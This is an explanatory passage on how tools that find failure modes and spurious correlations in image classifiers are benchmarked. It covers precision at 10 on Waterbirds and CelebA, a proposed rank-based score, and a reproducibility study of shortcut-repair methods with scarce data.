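According to the *GH-ESD* paper, Domino has a precision at 10 of 1.00 on Waterbirds. Konforti and colleagues measured 0.53 for Domino on an ordinary network trained on the same dataset, probably because the held-out images differed. Bird and background are not linked in the official validation set, so it has many examples of each failure mode for a tool to cluster. The imbalanced set that Konforti and colleagues used has only 44 waterbirds on land.

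The lopsided set is closer to what a developer would have, because building a validation set without the correlation requires already knowing which correlation to remove. Scores on the official set therefore show whether a tool can recognise a failure mode given plenty of examples, which is much easier than finding one in ordinary data.

Waterbirds no longer distinguishes between the newer tools under the easier conditions. The *GH-ESD* paper reports 1.00 for GH-ESD, FACTS, a variant of FACTS and Domino. On NICO++ at the 95% setting, it reports 0.27 for Domino, 0.62 for FACTS and 0.69 for GH-ESD, so that dataset can still show improvement.

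### What the scores leave out

In a test with known answers, a tool gets credit only for finding failures that someone has labelled. Johnson and colleagues point out that such tests therefore keep measuring whether tools can find the same few errors, annotated long ago in well-studied datasets. When CB-SLICE returned a cluster that matched no known failure mode, Konforti and colleagues could judge it only by looking at examples.

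Precision at 10 also does not penalise false alarms. A tool can add a hundred meaningless clusters to its list without lowering its score, and some of them may raise it by luck. On GESD, HiBug2's list was about 36 times as long as GH-ESD's, but precision at 10 does not account for list length. The false discovery rate would penalise the longer list, but on a trained network it would also count every real, unlabelled failure as a false alarm. It works best with simulated predictions or with datasets like SpotCheck and GESD, whose makers try to leave no unlabelled failures.

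A high score doesn't guarantee a useful result. The *GH-ESD* paper used the failure modes from four tools to retrain classifiers and measured accuracy on the worst group. One of the tools, LADDER, uses a language model to propose failure modes.

| Tool | Waterbirds: precision at 10 | Waterbirds: worst group after repair | CelebA: precision at 10 | CelebA: worst group after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
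| LADDER | 0.86 | 89.6% | 0.85 | 87.8% |
| Domino | 1.00 | 89.8% | 0.90 | 82.7% |
| FACTS | 1.00 | 88.9% | 0.90 | 60.0% |
| GH-ESD | 1.00 | 90.4% | 1.00 | 88.2% |

On CelebA, Domino and FACTS had the same precision at 10, but the classifiers repaired with them differed by almost 23 points. LADDER had the lowest precision of the four tools on both datasets, yet it led to a better repair than Domino or FACTS on CelebA. This may be partly because the researchers kept LADDER's own repair method, which trains a classifier for each failure mode and combines them. The other three tools shared one repair method, so the gap between Domino and FACTS is better evidence that precision at 10 leaves out something important. The metric covers only ten images, while retraining depends on how a tool scores all the others.

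### Scoring the order of the list

Precision at 10 ignores the order of a tool's list, but a developer with limited time looks only at the top. A better test would count how many clusters a person has to open before reaching each known failure mode.

1. For each failure mode, go down the tool's list to the first cluster in which at least eight of the ten most typical images belong to it.
2. Record the position of that cluster. If there is none, record one more than the length of the list.
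3. Average the positions over the failure modes.
4. Compare the result with the average for the same clusters in random order.

Suppose two tools return the same ten clusters, of which one matches waterbirds on land and another matches landbirds on water. Tool X ranks these two clusters 1st and 3rd, and tool Y ranks them 6th and 10th. Both tools have the same precision at 10, but the average position of the matching clusters is 2 for X and 8 for Y. In a random order of K clusters, the expected position of any cluster is (K + 1) / 2, or 5.5 here, so Y's order is worse than a random order would be on average.

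If *m* of the *K* clusters match the same failure mode, the expected position of the first match in a random order falls to (K + 1) / (m + 1). With three matches among ten clusters, it is 2.75. Each tool's ranking must therefore be compared with random order, because a tool that splits one failure mode into many clusters would otherwise seem good at ranking.

This count treats all failure modes as equally important. To test whether a tool ranks them by damage, researchers could instead plot the share of known excess errors a person has reached after opening each cluster. In the jointly trained Waterbirds model, landbirds on water have about 28 excess errors and waterbirds on land about 13. The first cluster therefore reaches 68% of the total if the tool lists landbirds on water first, but 32% if it lists waterbirds on land first.

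An unlabelled failure mode would distort both measures, because a tool that correctly ranked it first would seem to waste the person's time. Simulated predictions avoid this problem and would let researchers plant failure modes of different sizes and severity, so the correct order is known in advance. With a trained network, someone would first have to check on new images whether the top-ranked clusters that match no labelled failure mode are real failures.

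### When the exceptions almost disappear

Even the lopsided version of Waterbirds contains dozens of exceptions that a tool can use. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested whether methods for repairing shortcuts work in a harder case, when data are scarce, as they often are in medicine. Most of those methods need labels that show which images contain the shortcut, and the study obtained these labels by clustering heatmaps with SpRAy.

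They used five kinds of image: synthetic squares on bright or dark backgrounds, smiling faces with a faint or bold watermark, blond and non-blond people, tissue samples from two hospitals, and ovarian follicles of different sizes. For every kind except the follicles, they built two versions with 800 training and 200 validation images. In these versions, each group where the shortcut fails has only eight training images and two validation images.

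SpRAy gave no usable labels for four of the nine datasets: both versions of the blond-hair data, one version of the tissue data and one of the watermark data (the paper's text and its table disagree about which). Delzer and Bender had tried different layers of the network, four clustering algorithms and sorting the clusters by hand. They think the blond-hair data were difficult because the shortcut is gender, which a network has to infer from many small cues such as eyebrows, chin and makeup, so the heatmaps don't fall into distinct patterns. Some of the successes also took a lot of tuning, and Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have repeated them.

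The repair's results depended on the labels it used, and the true labels were not always better. One method, RR-ClArC, retrains the network to react less to the shortcut. On the follicles, it raised the average accuracy over the four groups from 72.5% to 79.8% with the true labels, but lowered it to 68.8% with SpRAy's. On one version of the squares, it reached 86.8% with SpRAy's labels and 79.6% with the true ones. Delzer and Bender attribute such swings to the validation set, which has only two images per exceptional group, too few to choose between settings.

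The same shortage would also make most error-searching tools fail. On that version of the squares, the network made five errors on the 200 validation images, an accuracy of 97.5%. Four of those errors came from the shortcut, because the network misclassified all four exceptional images. Each failure mode has only two images, so no tool could get a precision at 10 above 0.2 for either one. A person looking at the five errors by hand might well spot the pattern. On balanced test images, the network's average accuracy over the four groups was 51.1%, about the same as guessing.

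The study gives less evidence about other ways of finding the groups. Delzer and Bender knew of no broadly suitable alternative to SpRAy apart from labelling by hand, but they didn't test GEORGE, which Sohoni and colleagues had built to supply groups for retraining.

The most consistent repair method, CFKD, needs no group labels. It uses an image generator to change each picture just enough to flip the network's prediction, and a teacher then judges whether the true class has changed too. If the generator only made a watermark bolder and the prediction changed from "not smiling" to "smiling", the teacher would reject the new label, which exposes the shortcut. CFKD then adds the changed picture to the training set with its original label. It gave the highest average accuracy on six of the nine datasets. However, Bender is one of its developers, and the teacher in these tests was a network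 trained on balanced data. Someone who doesn't know the shortcut couldn't build such a network and would need a person to judge the pictures.
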